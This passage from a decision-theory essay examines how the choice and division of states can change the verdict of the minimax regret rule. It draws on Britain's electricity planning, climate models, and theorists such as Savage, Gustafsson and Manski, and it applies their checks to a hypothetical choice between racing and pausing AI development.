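In September 2016 Ofgem, the energy regulator, asked the operator to examine its method further. Gone Green was the only scenario in which the country met its 2050 target for cutting carbon emissions. Ofgem feared that including it would lead the operator, using the rule, to recommend building lines too early, or building lines that customers would hardly use.

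This table uses a small example from the review to show how this could happen. It replaces the review's numbered options and scenarios A and B with names that make the example resemble Ofgem's case.

| | Gone Green | Low need | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Build | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule favours building, but it would favour waiting if the Gone Green scenario were left out. Building has the higher expected value only if Gone Green has a probability of at least one quarter. Someone who gave that scenario a 10 per cent probability would expect to lose 0.6 by building.

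The problem is worse in real networks because the two mistakes differ in size. An operator that builds an unnecessary line loses at most what it spent, but if it fails to build a necessary one, payments to generators can keep rising as congestion grows. The review accepts that when the extreme scenarios are far apart, the one with the most congestion can largely determine the result.

The operator kept the rule anyway. It argued that it had too little relevant data to estimate the scenarios' probabilities, and that experts' opinions would reflect their interests. A gas shipper would probably rate a low-carbon scenario less likely than an offshore wind developer would. Anyone who controlled the probabilities could change a recommendation by altering one number, and the abuse would be hard to detect. Probabilities for scenarios would also imply probabilities for government policies that ministers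 had not yet settled.

A short list had practical advantages too. Each cost simulation took about 50 minutes, so the operator could not run the thousands that random sampling would require. With four scenarios, it could study the network in detail, and outsiders could inspect and challenge the assumptions. The operator consulted more than 350 organisations a year about these assumptions.

These are good reasons for using scenarios but weaker reasons for using minimax regret, because someone who cannot alter a probability can still lobby for a scenario to be included. In the example above, adding Gone Green has the same effect on the choice as raising its probability from zero to one half. The operator defended Gone Green as credible because it met the 2050 target, which makes the scenario important to plan for but does not show that it is likely.

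The operator had chosen this rule to avoid using probabilities, but it added two safeguards, the first of which brought them back as a check. It would calculate how probable the deciding scenario had to be for the recommendation to make sense on average, which is one quarter in the example. A committee of its own staff, with Ofgem observing, would then examine the close cases and vote on them.

### Nineteen scenarios and the two that mattered

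The operator also used the rule to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for a coming winter. *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) re-examined the 2015 recommendation for the winter of 2019–20, which drew on 19 scenarios. Capacity cost £49,000 per megawatt a year, and each megawatt-hour of unmet demand counted as a £17,000 loss.

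The minimax regret choice was 47.8 gigawatts. Only two of the 19 scenarios determined that figure, one with low demand and one with a cold winter, which is consistent with the earlier result for a single quantity. Both were minor variants of the main scenarios. Zachary objected that planners could easily give such scenarios too little thought, even though the whole recommendation depended on how they defined them.

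The minimax regret answer was still reasonable in this case. Giving all 19 scenarios equal probabilities led to 48.0 gigawatts, and giving only the five main ones equal probabilities led to 47.7. Leaving out a scenario supplied by the government raised these figures to 48.1 and 48.0. These results differed from the minimax regret choice by at most 0.3 gigawatts, or about £15 million a year in capacity costs. Zachary attributes the agreement to the fairly even spacing of the scenarios and the similar shapes of their cost curves.

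A less even list could have moved the result a long way. Suppose that each extra gigawatt reduces the expected cost of shortages by the same proportion in every scenario. Zachary shows that the minimax regret capacity is then

*x* = (1/λ) ln[λ(*b*₂ − *b*₁) / (*c*(ln *b*₂ − ln *b*₁))],

where *b*₁ and *b*₂ measure the risk of shortage in the mildest and most severe scenarios, λ is the rate at which capacity reduces that risk, and *c* is the cost of capacity.

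In an invented case where λ is 1 per gigawatt and the best capacity is 46 gigawatts in the mildest scenario and 48 in the most severe, the formula gives about 47.16 gigawatts. Adding a scenario with a best capacity of 49 gigawatts raises the choice to 47.85. The extra 0.69 gigawatts would cost about £34 million a year, and the formula would require it even if the new scenario had a probability of one in a thousand. Adding a scenario with a best capacity of 45 gigawatts instead would lower the choice by only 0.31, because having too little capacity costs more than having too much.

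Anderson and Zachary report that the operator examined its extreme scenarios thoroughly in 2017, after seeing this analysis, and that its recommendation that year held up. In 2021 the government's panel of technical experts still worried that the two scenarios that decided the result might be too extreme.

### Circles, separate projects and missing scenarios

In an earlier example from Anderson and Zachary, minimax regret selects an option that no set of probabilities would favour. They also show that the rule's choices between pairs of options can form a cycle. The following invented costs produce the same pattern.

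| Cost | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan x | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan y | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan z | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If only x and y are available, the largest regret is 2 for x and 1 for y, so the rule picks y. It picks z over y and x over z by the same calculation. A committee that compared two plans and then compared the winner with the third would always choose the plan it considered last. If it compared all three at once, the plans would tie.

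The result can also depend on whether planners consider projects separately or together. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two identical projects costs 3 in scenario A if it goes ahead, and 4 in scenario B if it does not. Each project should go ahead when considered separately, because 3 is less than 4. Considering them together gives this table, in which the costs are also the regrets.

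| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| One project | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both projects | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The rule now selects only one of the two, although the costs simply add up and neither project affects the other.

Their most striking example has three possible projects, X, Y and Z, and five scenarios. Minimax regret rejects every project when all five scenarios are included, but removing any one scenario changes the decision.

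| Scenario removed | Projects chosen |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| A | X and Y |
| B | X, Y and Z |
| C | X and Z |
| D | Y |
| E | Z |

Removing scenario B changes the decision from building nothing to building everything. Expected cost also depends on the list of scenarios, but less so in this example. If the scenarios are equally likely, building Y and Z is one of the best choices when all five are included, and it remains so if B, D or E is removed, but not if A or C is.

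Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for contracts could exploit the minimax regret rule. If an option is the best in even one scenario, somebody can always make it the minimax regret choice by inventing another option. One remedy is to measure regret against the median of the available outcomes instead of the best, which gives an invented option less influence.

Their other remedy is for planners to group the scenarios around core ones and state only that the extreme variants are less likely than the core. Planners then calculate each option's highest expected regret under any probabilities that fit these statements, and choose the option with the lowest result. Suppose Gone Green is an extreme variant of the "low need" scenario and can be at most as likely as it. The highest expected regret is then 1.5 for waiting and 1 for building, so building still wins. If Gone Green can be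 at most a third as likely, waiting wins because its figure falls to 0.75.

This remedy still requires judgments about likelihood, though less precise ones than a full set of probabilities. Anderson and Zachary also prove a limit on any rule that scores each option by a continuous function of its regrets, where larger regrets never improve the score. With three or more options, such a rule's choice can be unaffected by the unchosen alternatives only if the rule is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities.

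### The search for a replacement

NESO has since looked for another way to choose network investments. Its *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Decision Making Tool (CSNP)* explains that NESO is moving to a single pathway for the near term and will use a range of pathways only for later years. Minimax regret cannot guard against uncertainty when there is only one state.

Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025), in *CSNP*, a report commissioned for the new plan, described least worst regret as the tool still in use and recommended replacing it with robust Bayesian analysis. Zachary co-wrote the report, so the recommendation is not independent of the earlier criticism. NESO's *CSNP Decision Making Tool* says the operator "historically" used least worst regret. Writing in 2022, Anderson and Zachary found the rule still in use for generating capacity.

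Robust Bayesian analysis finds the option with the lowest expected cost under each of many combinations of scenario probabilities. Palmer and colleagues tested it on data representative of a past network decision, with five possible reinforcements and four scenarios. Minimax regret selected all five reinforcements, and the same choice had the lowest expected cost in 99.4 per cent of the combinations.

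They then raised the cost of building all five by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04 per cent. The best choice under both minimax regret and the new method was now to leave out reinforcement D. The new method also showed planners that the decision was close, because leaving out D was best in only 57 per cent of combinations. Choosing wrongly would have added little to total costs of about £25 billion, since the expected regret of either choice stayed below £10 million under all the probabilities tried.

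The percentages also depend on how the analyst divides the scenarios. In the Gone Green example, building is best whenever that scenario's probability is above one quarter. If the analyst samples all combinations of probabilities evenly, building is best in 75 per cent of them. Splitting Gone Green into two exact copies raises this to about 94 per cent, and splitting "low need" instead lowers it to about 56 per cent. Minimax regret would give the same answer in all three cases. Palmer and colleagues label such percentages "confidence" and suggest quoting them to the public, who could easily mistake them for the probability that a decision is right.

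Planners can also keep minimax regret but multiply each scenario's regrets by a weight. Palmer and colleagues mention a proposal for NESO to do this. Dominitz and Manski suggest weights between 0 and 1 that express how far a state belongs on the list and, unlike probabilities, need not add up to 1. If "low need" has a weight of 1, giving Gone Green any weight below one third changes the verdict from building to waiting. Lobbyists could argue over these weights just as they could over probabilities.

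### Climate models and discount rates as states

Economists use integrated assessment models, which link emissions to warming and warming to economic damage, to compare climate policies. Different theories can fit the available data but predict different outcomes for the same policy. Scientists often choose the simplest theory, but Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. He would rather compare policies across the theories that fit the data.

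In 2021 Manski, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio applied this idea to six climate models. They treated each model as a state and used minimax regret to avoid deciding how much weight each model deserved. Adding a seventh model would change such a choice only if the chosen policy had a larger regret under that model than under any of the six.

In 2022 the three economists added uncertainty about the discount rate, which determines how much less a cost counts for each year it lies in the future. Minimax regret pointed to a fairly low rate of 2 per cent a year. Under most of the assumptions they tried about costs and damage, the resulting policy kept warming below 2°C.

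An invented example shows why the range of discount rates matters so much. Suppose that spending 100 now would prevent damage of 2,000 a century from now.

| Discount rate | Value today of the damage prevented | Regret of spending | Regret of not spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 739 | 0 | 639 |
| 2% | 276 | 0 | 176 |
| 3% | 104 | 0 | 4 |
| 7% | 2 | 98 | 0 |

Minimax regret favours spending if the list of rates runs from 1 or 2 per cent up to 7, but favours not spending if the list starts at 3 per cent. The lowest rate has great influence because, as with power lines, needless spending can waste no more than its cost, while the regret of doing too little has no such limit.

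People disagree about discount rates partly because they disagree about how much future generations matter. An analyst who lists several rates as states is therefore including moral views alongside facts about the climate. No later evidence will show which of these moral views was correct, so the regret calculated under each rate measures how far a policy falls short by one ethical standard.

### Using the planners' checks on AI

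The planners' checks also work on tables about AI. In the earlier five-state example, minimax regret favours pausing, but it favours racing if the state in which alignment is hard, the rival abstains and no warning comes is removed. Removing any one of the other four states doesn't change the verdict.

NESO's other check is to calculate how likely the deciding states would have to be to support the verdict. Pausing leads by 90 in the state with no warning, and racing leads by 60 in the state that favours it most. If these were the only two states, pausing would have the higher expected value if the no-warning state had a probability above 40 per cent. By the analyst's own figures, that state has only about 11 per cent of their combined probability. A committee like NESO's would want to question the verdict before acting on it.

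The reassuring result for generating capacity is harder to apply to AI. The capacity scenarios differed mainly in how much capacity the country would need, so planners could arrange them along a line and see whether they were evenly spaced. AI scenarios differ in how hard alignment is, what rivals do and whether warnings come. Electricity planners also had detailed models of demand and costs, and a price for each unit of unmet demand. Nobody has a comparable model of a race to build superintelligence, or an agreed price for losing control of it.

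Electricity planners could also correct many of their mistakes the following year. A government that reviewed its AI policy annually could limit the regret of a needless pause to a year's lost benefits, provided no rival used the year to gain a permanent lead. Annual reviews would not limit the regret of racing if an AI system escaped control before the next review.

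## Arguments for one right way to divide the states

The planners' checks can show that a verdict depends on a single state, but not whether the table should include that state. If only one division of the possibilities were correct, nobody could properly change a verdict by choosing a different division. The oldest standard for judging a division comes from Savage.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage's ideal was a person who makes a single decision about how to live from now on, with a plan for every state the world might be in. He called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand, because nobody could meet it even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead simplify their problems into what he called small worlds, while the fully detailed version is the grand world.

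Each state of a small world covers many states of the grand world, and the outcomes are coarse too. In Savage's example, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep his thousand dollars. Owning the convertible counts as one outcome, though its value depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm and whether illness in the family leaves him short of money.

By Savage's standard, a small world is sound if its probabilities and values agree with those of the grand world. He proved that the values agree whenever a person's choices satisfy his postulates, but the probabilities may still differ. Suppose a government thinks its rivals are equally likely to build advanced AI or abstain, and a trade deal is worth 2 points if they build and 10 if they abstain. An analyst who treats the deal as one outcome with one value would wrongly infer, from the government's choices among bets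 with the deal as the prize, that it puts the probability of building at (2 × 0.5)/(2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.5), or one sixth.

A lottery avoids this problem because the winning number doesn't affect what a car is worth to the winner, but whether rivals build superintelligence could affect the value of almost everything. Savage thought people would rarely be misled in this way, but he couldn't find a usable test and considered that "ground for caution". He also couldn't state rules for selecting a small world, and left that to judgment and experience. Although he noted that people mostly agree in practice, they don't agree on racing and pausing.

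Savage's standard concerns expected utility, but minimax regret could have a similar one, under which a small table is sound if it gives the same verdict as the grand one. If the earlier five-state example stands in for the grand world, the right verdict is to pause. The table that lists only easy and hard alignment also favours pausing, but the more detailed four-state table favours racing. Adding detail therefore doesn't bring an analyst steadily closer to the right verdict. The only sure way to check a small table is to write down the grand one, which would make the small table unnecessary.

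Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage wanted to confine his theory to small worlds. Savage expected people to make snap judgments and then revise them until they were consistent, as he did himself after Maurice Allais exposed an inconsistency in his choices between gambles. That works only if people can consider in advance everything they might later learn. Binmore thinks this is impossible in science, because nobody can guess which states future researchers will consider reasonable. He gives the example of Newton, whom nobody would blame for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

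One alternative is to accept that a bigger table may change the choice. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "a fact of life" and treats every verdict as provisional, open to revision as the decision maker enlarges the table. A critic might object that someone could commit to one act and then, after more thought, to a second, and that the two together guarantee a loss. The paper answers that nobody would take the second act after committing to the first. This approach suits a pause better than racing, because a government can end a pause when a better table favours racing but can't take back an AI system that has escaped control. It also doesn't settle when to stop enlarging the table and act.

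### A state for every combination of outcomes

Another candidate for the correct division has one state for every way of assigning outcomes to acts, so it requires no judgment about which states are realistic. Two acts and two outcomes give four states, and four acts and two outcomes give 16. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, recommends starting from this full list. Doing so makes it easy to see when a shorter list leaves something out.

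Schipper uses the Ellsberg paradox to show how much omitting a state can matter. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on green, but would rather bet on "green or blue" than on "red or blue". The first choice suggests that red is more likely than green, and the second suggests the reverse, so expected utility seems unable to explain both. But a wary participant might think there are 30 balls of each colour and one brown ball, which would pay out on the two bets people prefer and not on the other two. With a prize of $100, the expected payoff would then be about $34 for red and $33 for green, and about $67 for "green or blue" and $66 for "red or blue". Adding this one state, which the experimenter never listed, makes both choices consistent with expected utility.

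Under minimax regret, the complete list of states always produces a tie. For each act, it includes a state in which that act brings the worst outcome and another act brings the best, so every act has the same largest regret, the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The five-state example contains seven different outcomes, so the complete list has 49 states, and racing and pausing both have a largest regret of 90. The combinations considered earlier paired only the outcomes each act was already thought to have, but in the complete list racing can also bring any result that pausing might, and vice versa.

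To get a verdict, an analyst again has to rule out some states, such as the one in which racing brings 90 and pausing brings 0.

### Gustafsson's theorem

Gustafsson takes a different line. The division of states is a problem for every plausible rule that works without probabilities, so it cannot count against one rule in particular. His theorem concerns five conditions:

- Adding an option does not change how two existing options compare.
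- Two options tie if they are the only ones available and swapping two states, neither of them more probable than the other, turns one option into the other.
- Splitting a state into exact copies changes nothing.
- An option that is at least as good as another in every state, and better in some, ranks higher.
- Preferences are transitive.

Gustafsson's proof that no rule can satisfy all five conditions starts with Situation Three, which has two options and two states. Option X scores 2 and 1, and option Y scores 1 and 2. Swapping the states turns X into Y, so they tie. Situation Four splits the second state into two copies, so X scores 2, 1, 1 and Y scores 1, 2, 2. They still tie. Situation Five adds option Z.

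| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Adding Z cannot change how X and Y compare, so X and Y tie here too. Situation Six removes X. Swapping the first and third states now turns Y into Z, so Y and Z tie, and they must still tie when X is added back. X and Z both tie with Y, so they must tie with each other. But Z is as good as X in the first and third states and better in the second, so it should rank higher, which means the conditions cannot all hold.

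Minimax regret satisfies the condition about copies but violates two others, as the table's last column shows. All three options have a largest regret of 1, so the rule ranks Z no higher than X, even though Z is never worse than X and sometimes better. If X and Z were the only options, Z would have no regret and would win. Adding Y raises the best available score in the third state from 1 to 2, which gives Z a regret of 1, so Z only ties with X. An analyst could break such ties in favour of the better option, but then Z would beat X while both still tied with Y, which violates transitivity.

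According to Gustafsson, maximin and the Hurwicz rule also violate the condition about options that are never worse, and the Laplace rule violates the condition about copies.

Neither of minimax regret's failures can occur when racing and pausing are the only options. One failure requires a third option by definition. The other cannot occur because if one of two acts is never worse and sometimes better, it has no regret and the other has some, so minimax regret chooses the first. However, governments have other options, such as slowing down by half or building until a warning comes.

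The theorem is a weaker defence of minimax regret than it may appear. It concerns exact copies of states, which minimax regret already handles correctly. The reversals in the five-state example come from splitting a state into worlds where racing turns out differently, and the theorem doesn't require any rule to change its verdict after such splits. The theorem also applies only to people who assign no probabilities to the states.

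### Separating states by possible acts

Gustafsson also considers a principle that counts two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Outcomes count as different unless reason requires a person to be indifferent between them. The principle covers all possible options because, if it covered only the available ones, adding an option could change the list of states and therefore the ranking of the old options.

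This principle favours the five-state table over the four-state one, because racing turns out differently with and without a warning. But Gustafsson worries that it would greatly increase the number of states, since for almost any way of splitting a state in two, some possible act would turn out differently in each half. The principle would even require separate states for snow and no snow in Oslo, because a person could bet on it. Twenty yes-or-no questions that someone could bet on would give more than a million states.

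The splits about snow are harmless for minimax regret, but the principle would also separate every state in which AI development or a rival's response went slightly differently. The analyst would then return to the grand world, where the verdict depends on the two most extreme states.

In the blog post *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, Schwarz objects to the principle when it is combined with the Laplace rule. Suppose someone has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can win £1 by betting correctly on whether the next one is black. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour than to be black, and a possible bet could distinguish each of these ways. If every such state gets the same probability, the person should bet against black. Schwarz also doubts that the proposal is coherent, because the number of states is probably infinite.

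Minimax regret does little better with the ravens. Both bets have a largest regret of £1, so the rule ranks them equally however many black ravens the person has seen.

More broadly, Schwarz thinks that people can always assign probabilities, if only vague ones, and that every rule for doing without them is terrible. He imagines finding a plastic bag in a park. A friend offers a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron with certain initials on it in green ink, in which case the finder owes a penny. The finder should reject the offer under maximin but accept it under minimax regret, because refusing could cost a million pounds and accepting could cost only a penny. But if the possible loss were a million pounds and one penny, minimax regret would also require rejecting the offer, which almost everybody would think foolish.

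Schwarz is less critical of a version based on Roger White's idea that two states deserve equal probability when the evidence is neutral between them. The ravens are no problem for this version, because the evidence clearly favours black. But Schwarz points out that it is no longer a rule for people without probabilities, because it starts by giving them probabilities. A government would have to judge whether the evidence is neutral between easy and hard alignment, which is much of what people already disagree about.

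### Averaging with probabilities

Expected utility gives the same answer from a coarse table of states and a fine one, provided that the value of each merged outcome is the probability-weighted average of the detailed outcomes it covers (Thoma and Weisberg 2017, *Risk writ large*). The encyclopedia entry *Savage, Leonard James* credits Joyce with a version of the theory that achieves Savage's aim in this way, using small worlds instead of the grand one.

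Both the weights and the independence of the states matter. In the five-state example, racing is worth 68.5 and pausing 55.5 when hard alignment has a probability of 0.2. If the analyst merges easy and hard alignment by taking the midpoint, that probability becomes 0.5. Racing then falls to 51.25 and pausing rises to 56.25, so pausing wins.

Now suppose haste makes alignment harder, so that the probability of hard alignment is 0.5 if the government races and 0.2 if it pauses. Racing is then worth 51.25 and pausing still 55.5. Using 0.2 for both acts would wrongly rank racing above pausing. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a formula from Jeffrey's theory that weights each outcome by the probability of its state given the act. The formula gives the same answer under any division of the states, even when the states depend on the act. But it also counts a mere correlation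 between our choice and a rival's as a reason to act, and a user of Lewis's dependency hypotheses would reject that reason.

The probabilities must also stay fixed while the table changes. *Rival formalizations of a decision problem*, a forum post, discusses an example from a 2009 textbook by Peterson. A photographer hears that an actress will appear in Paris, Los Angeles or New York. Photographs would bring these net gains:

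| | Paris | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in America | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Go to Paris | $5,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |

If the three cities are equally likely, staying is worth about $6,667 and going about $5,667. If the photographer first merges the American cities and then treats Paris and America as equally likely, staying is worth $5,000 and going $5,500. Several readers replied that the second calculation describes a different problem, because it raises the probability of Paris from one third to one half. Minimax regret favours going to Paris in both tables, because the largest regret is $4,000 for going and $5,000 for staying.

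One reader suggested finding the probability at which the choice changes and asking whether Paris is more likely than that. The threshold is 4/9 (the reader's figure of 4/11 is an arithmetic error). For hard alignment in the five-state example, the threshold is 5/12, as found earlier. Asking whether hard alignment is more likely than that is useful because it replaces an argument about tables with a question about alignment.

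The usual reply is that nobody can answer the question with authority. Binmore stresses that Savage's theory requires a person's probabilities to be consistent but not accurate. A government could satisfy the theory with a probability of either 0.2 or 0.6 that alignment is hard, and would race at 0.2 and pause at 0.6. The way the states are divided doesn't affect the expected utility calculation, but it can affect the judgments that go into it, as it did with the expert whose answer crossed the threshold between racing and pausing when the questionnaire's categories changed.

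Rules that are sensitive to the division can also give the same gamble different values depending on how its outcomes are described. Thoma and Weisberg examine Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which can give extra weight to bad outcomes. Under the settings in their example, a gamble with equal chances of 0, 1 and 2 is worth 5/9. Merging the outcomes 0 and 1 lowers its value to 4/9, even though the merged outcome gets its own risk-weighted value. Buchak therefore wants people to apply the rule only to outcomes described in full.

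But full descriptions can remove what made Buchak's rule attractive. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The rule also ranks the certain million higher if the prizes are fixed. When Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a range of ways the winner's life might go, the rule ranked the gamble higher, because the certain million no longer guaranteed a good life.

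Minimax regret involves a similar choice between small tables and full descriptions. In a small table, the rule appeals to people because it highlights a few mistakes that a government would badly want to avoid. In a full enough description, either racing or pausing could turn out to be a terrible mistake, and the rule comes close to ranking them equally. Thoma and Weisberg quote McClennen's view that people have to stop describing outcomes somewhere and may decide for themselves where. That view permits small tables, but it gives a government no reason to accept somebody else's stopping point.

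### Degrees of membership

Dominitz and Manski want to make the decision about which states to list less rigid. They had earlier advised people to use a "realistic" list, because a list that is too short can make one act wrongly appear worse than another in every state, and a list that is too long can hide the fact that one act is worse in every realistic state. They later judged this advice too vague to follow because they could not define "realistic".

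Their answer is the kind of weight used earlier for Gone Green, which they call a degree of membership. If μ(*s*) is the degree of membership of state *s*, the weighted regret of act *a* in that state is

μ(*s*) × [maximum of v(*b*, *s*) over all available acts *b* − v(*a*, *s*)],

and the rule picks the act whose largest weighted regret is smallest. Ordinary minimax regret is the case in which every listed state has a weight of 1. The analyst can change one weight and leave the others alone, which is impossible with probabilities.

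Dominitz and Manski propose three tests for such a rule. It should never rank an act below another that it matches or beats in every state with a positive weight. It should ignore states with a weight of 0. And if it already picks the best act for some state, giving that state more weight should not make it pick a different one. Weighted regret passes all three. Weighted maximin can fail the second. If the no-warning state in the five-state example has a weight of 0, both acts get a weighted value of 0 there. That becomes the worst value for each, so the acts tie because of a state the analyst has ruled out.

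Weighted regret gives a sensible result in the same example. Suppose every state has a weight of 1 except the one with hard alignment, an abstaining rival and no warning. Racing's largest weighted regret is 90 times that state's weight, as long as the product exceeds 20, and pausing's is 60. Pausing is therefore the better choice when the weight is above two thirds. At a weight of 0.7, the regrets are 63 for racing and 60 for pausing, and at 0.6 they are 54 and 60.

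Weighting the states replaces the question of whether to list the no-warning state with the question of whether its weight should be above or below two thirds, and it's hard to know what would count as evidence for either answer. By the analyst's own probabilities, the no-warning state is only an eighth as likely as the state that gives pausing its regret of 60. But the weight is a degree of membership, which Dominitz and Manski insist is not a likelihood. They chose the term "membership" for its neutrality, after rejecting words such as "credibility", which Manski had found to be defined circularly in the *Oxford English Dictionary*. They plan to study whether real decision makers can supply the weights and find them useful.

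With weights, splitting a state into exact copies can also change the verdict, which cannot happen under ordinary minimax regret. Suppose an analyst splits the no-warning state, which has a weight of 1, into two copies. If each copy keeps the full weight, racing's largest regret remains 90 and pausing wins. If the analyst divides the weight equally, as one would a probability, racing's weighted regret in each copy is only 45, and racing wins. None of the three tests covers splitting, so an analyst who uses the weights needs another rule that each copy keeps the original's full weight.

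### Surprises that nobody listed

Some possibilities are missing from a table because nobody has thought of them. Dominitz and Manski cite a study by Cogley and Sargent of why the Federal Reserve was slow to fight inflation in the 1970s. The study gave the bank three economic models to choose from, starting in 1960, although economists had not yet developed two of them. Cogley and Sargent accounted for this by giving each of those two a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think the missing models belonged in a residual state, a catch-all for possibilities that have no description.

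An analyst can't fill in the values for such a state, but may be able to put an upper limit on how much the acts' values could differ in it. Suppose racing is ahead in the listed states and pausing is the safer act. Let *R* be the weight of the residual state and *U* the most by which pausing could beat racing there. Pausing takes over if *R* × *U* is at least pausing's largest weighted regret across the listed and residual states.

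In the four-state table, the largest regrets are 50 for racing and 60 for pausing. If surprises could only hurt racing, minimax regret would favor pausing once *R* × *U* exceeded 60, which requires *R* above 0.6 when *U* is 100.

Dominitz and Manski connect this condition with the precautionary principle, using an argument by Grant and Quiggin. When people understand one option's consequences but the other carries unknown dangers, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the harm from the second, provided that most surprises are unpleasant. Their example is climate policy, where warming might exceed every model's forecast and rapid cuts in emissions might be the safe choice.

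In the AI case, each side can claim to have the safe option. A supporter of pausing could cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. A supporter of racing could reply that a rival might make a breakthrough that inspectors don't know to look for, or that there might be a disaster unrelated to AI that better AI would have prevented. Nobody has experienced a long international halt to AI development, so its consequences aren't well understood either. If the five-state table is the starting point and surprises can only hurt pausing, racing wins once *R* × *U* exceeds 90, where *U* is now the largest amount by which racing could beat pausing.

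Suppose instead that surprises could hurt either act by up to the same amount. The residual state then adds a regret of the same size, *R* × *U*, to each act's list. If that regret is small, the verdict stays the same, and if it is large, the acts tie, but it can never reverse the verdict. A catch-all state favours one act only if the analyst already has reason to think that surprises will mostly hurt the other.

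### Publishing the choice of states

An analyst who cannot prove that one division is correct can at least show readers how much the verdict depends on it. Manski lists "specifying assumptions to generate a predetermined conclusion" among the practices that give policy research unwarranted certainty, and he classes it as confusing science with advocacy. An analyst can easily do this by choosing which states to list, because readers tend to check the numbers in a table and overlook the states it omits.

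Another of his examples is confident predictions that conflict because they rest on different assumptions. In the five-state example, one analyst could publish the table of the rival's choices and recommend racing, while another could publish the alignment table and recommend pausing. If both published both tables, readers could see that the analysts disagree because they averaged over different things.

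The most useful figure to publish is the difference that would reverse the verdict. For the four-state table, this is anything above 60 points in favour of pausing. The analyst should also report that the no-warning state has a difference of 90 points and that they give it a probability of only 5 per cent. Critics could then focus on whether such a world is possible and whether racing would go that badly in it.

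Readers should also learn who chose the states and whether the chooser wanted a particular answer. A company that hopes to race or a group that campaigns for a pause has as much reason to favour certain states as the gas shippers and wind developers had to favour certain probabilities. Asking opponents to nominate states would help expose omissions, but it would not settle the verdict, because including both sides' worst cases would bring the maximum regrets of racing and pausing closer to a tie.

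Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Applied to states, this means that deleting any from the complete list makes a verdict easier to reach but harder to defend. Manski wants researchers to admit when the evidence supports only a weak conclusion, but he also observes that the public rewards simple analyses with firm recommendations. A minister given four tables with alternating verdicts may pick the one that suits the government.

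Counting the groupings that favour each option would be no better. Although 29 of the 52 groupings (56 per cent) favour racing, that share does not measure the strength of the case for it, since starting with six states would give 203 groupings and probably a different share. The government still has to decide which differences between possible worlds matter.
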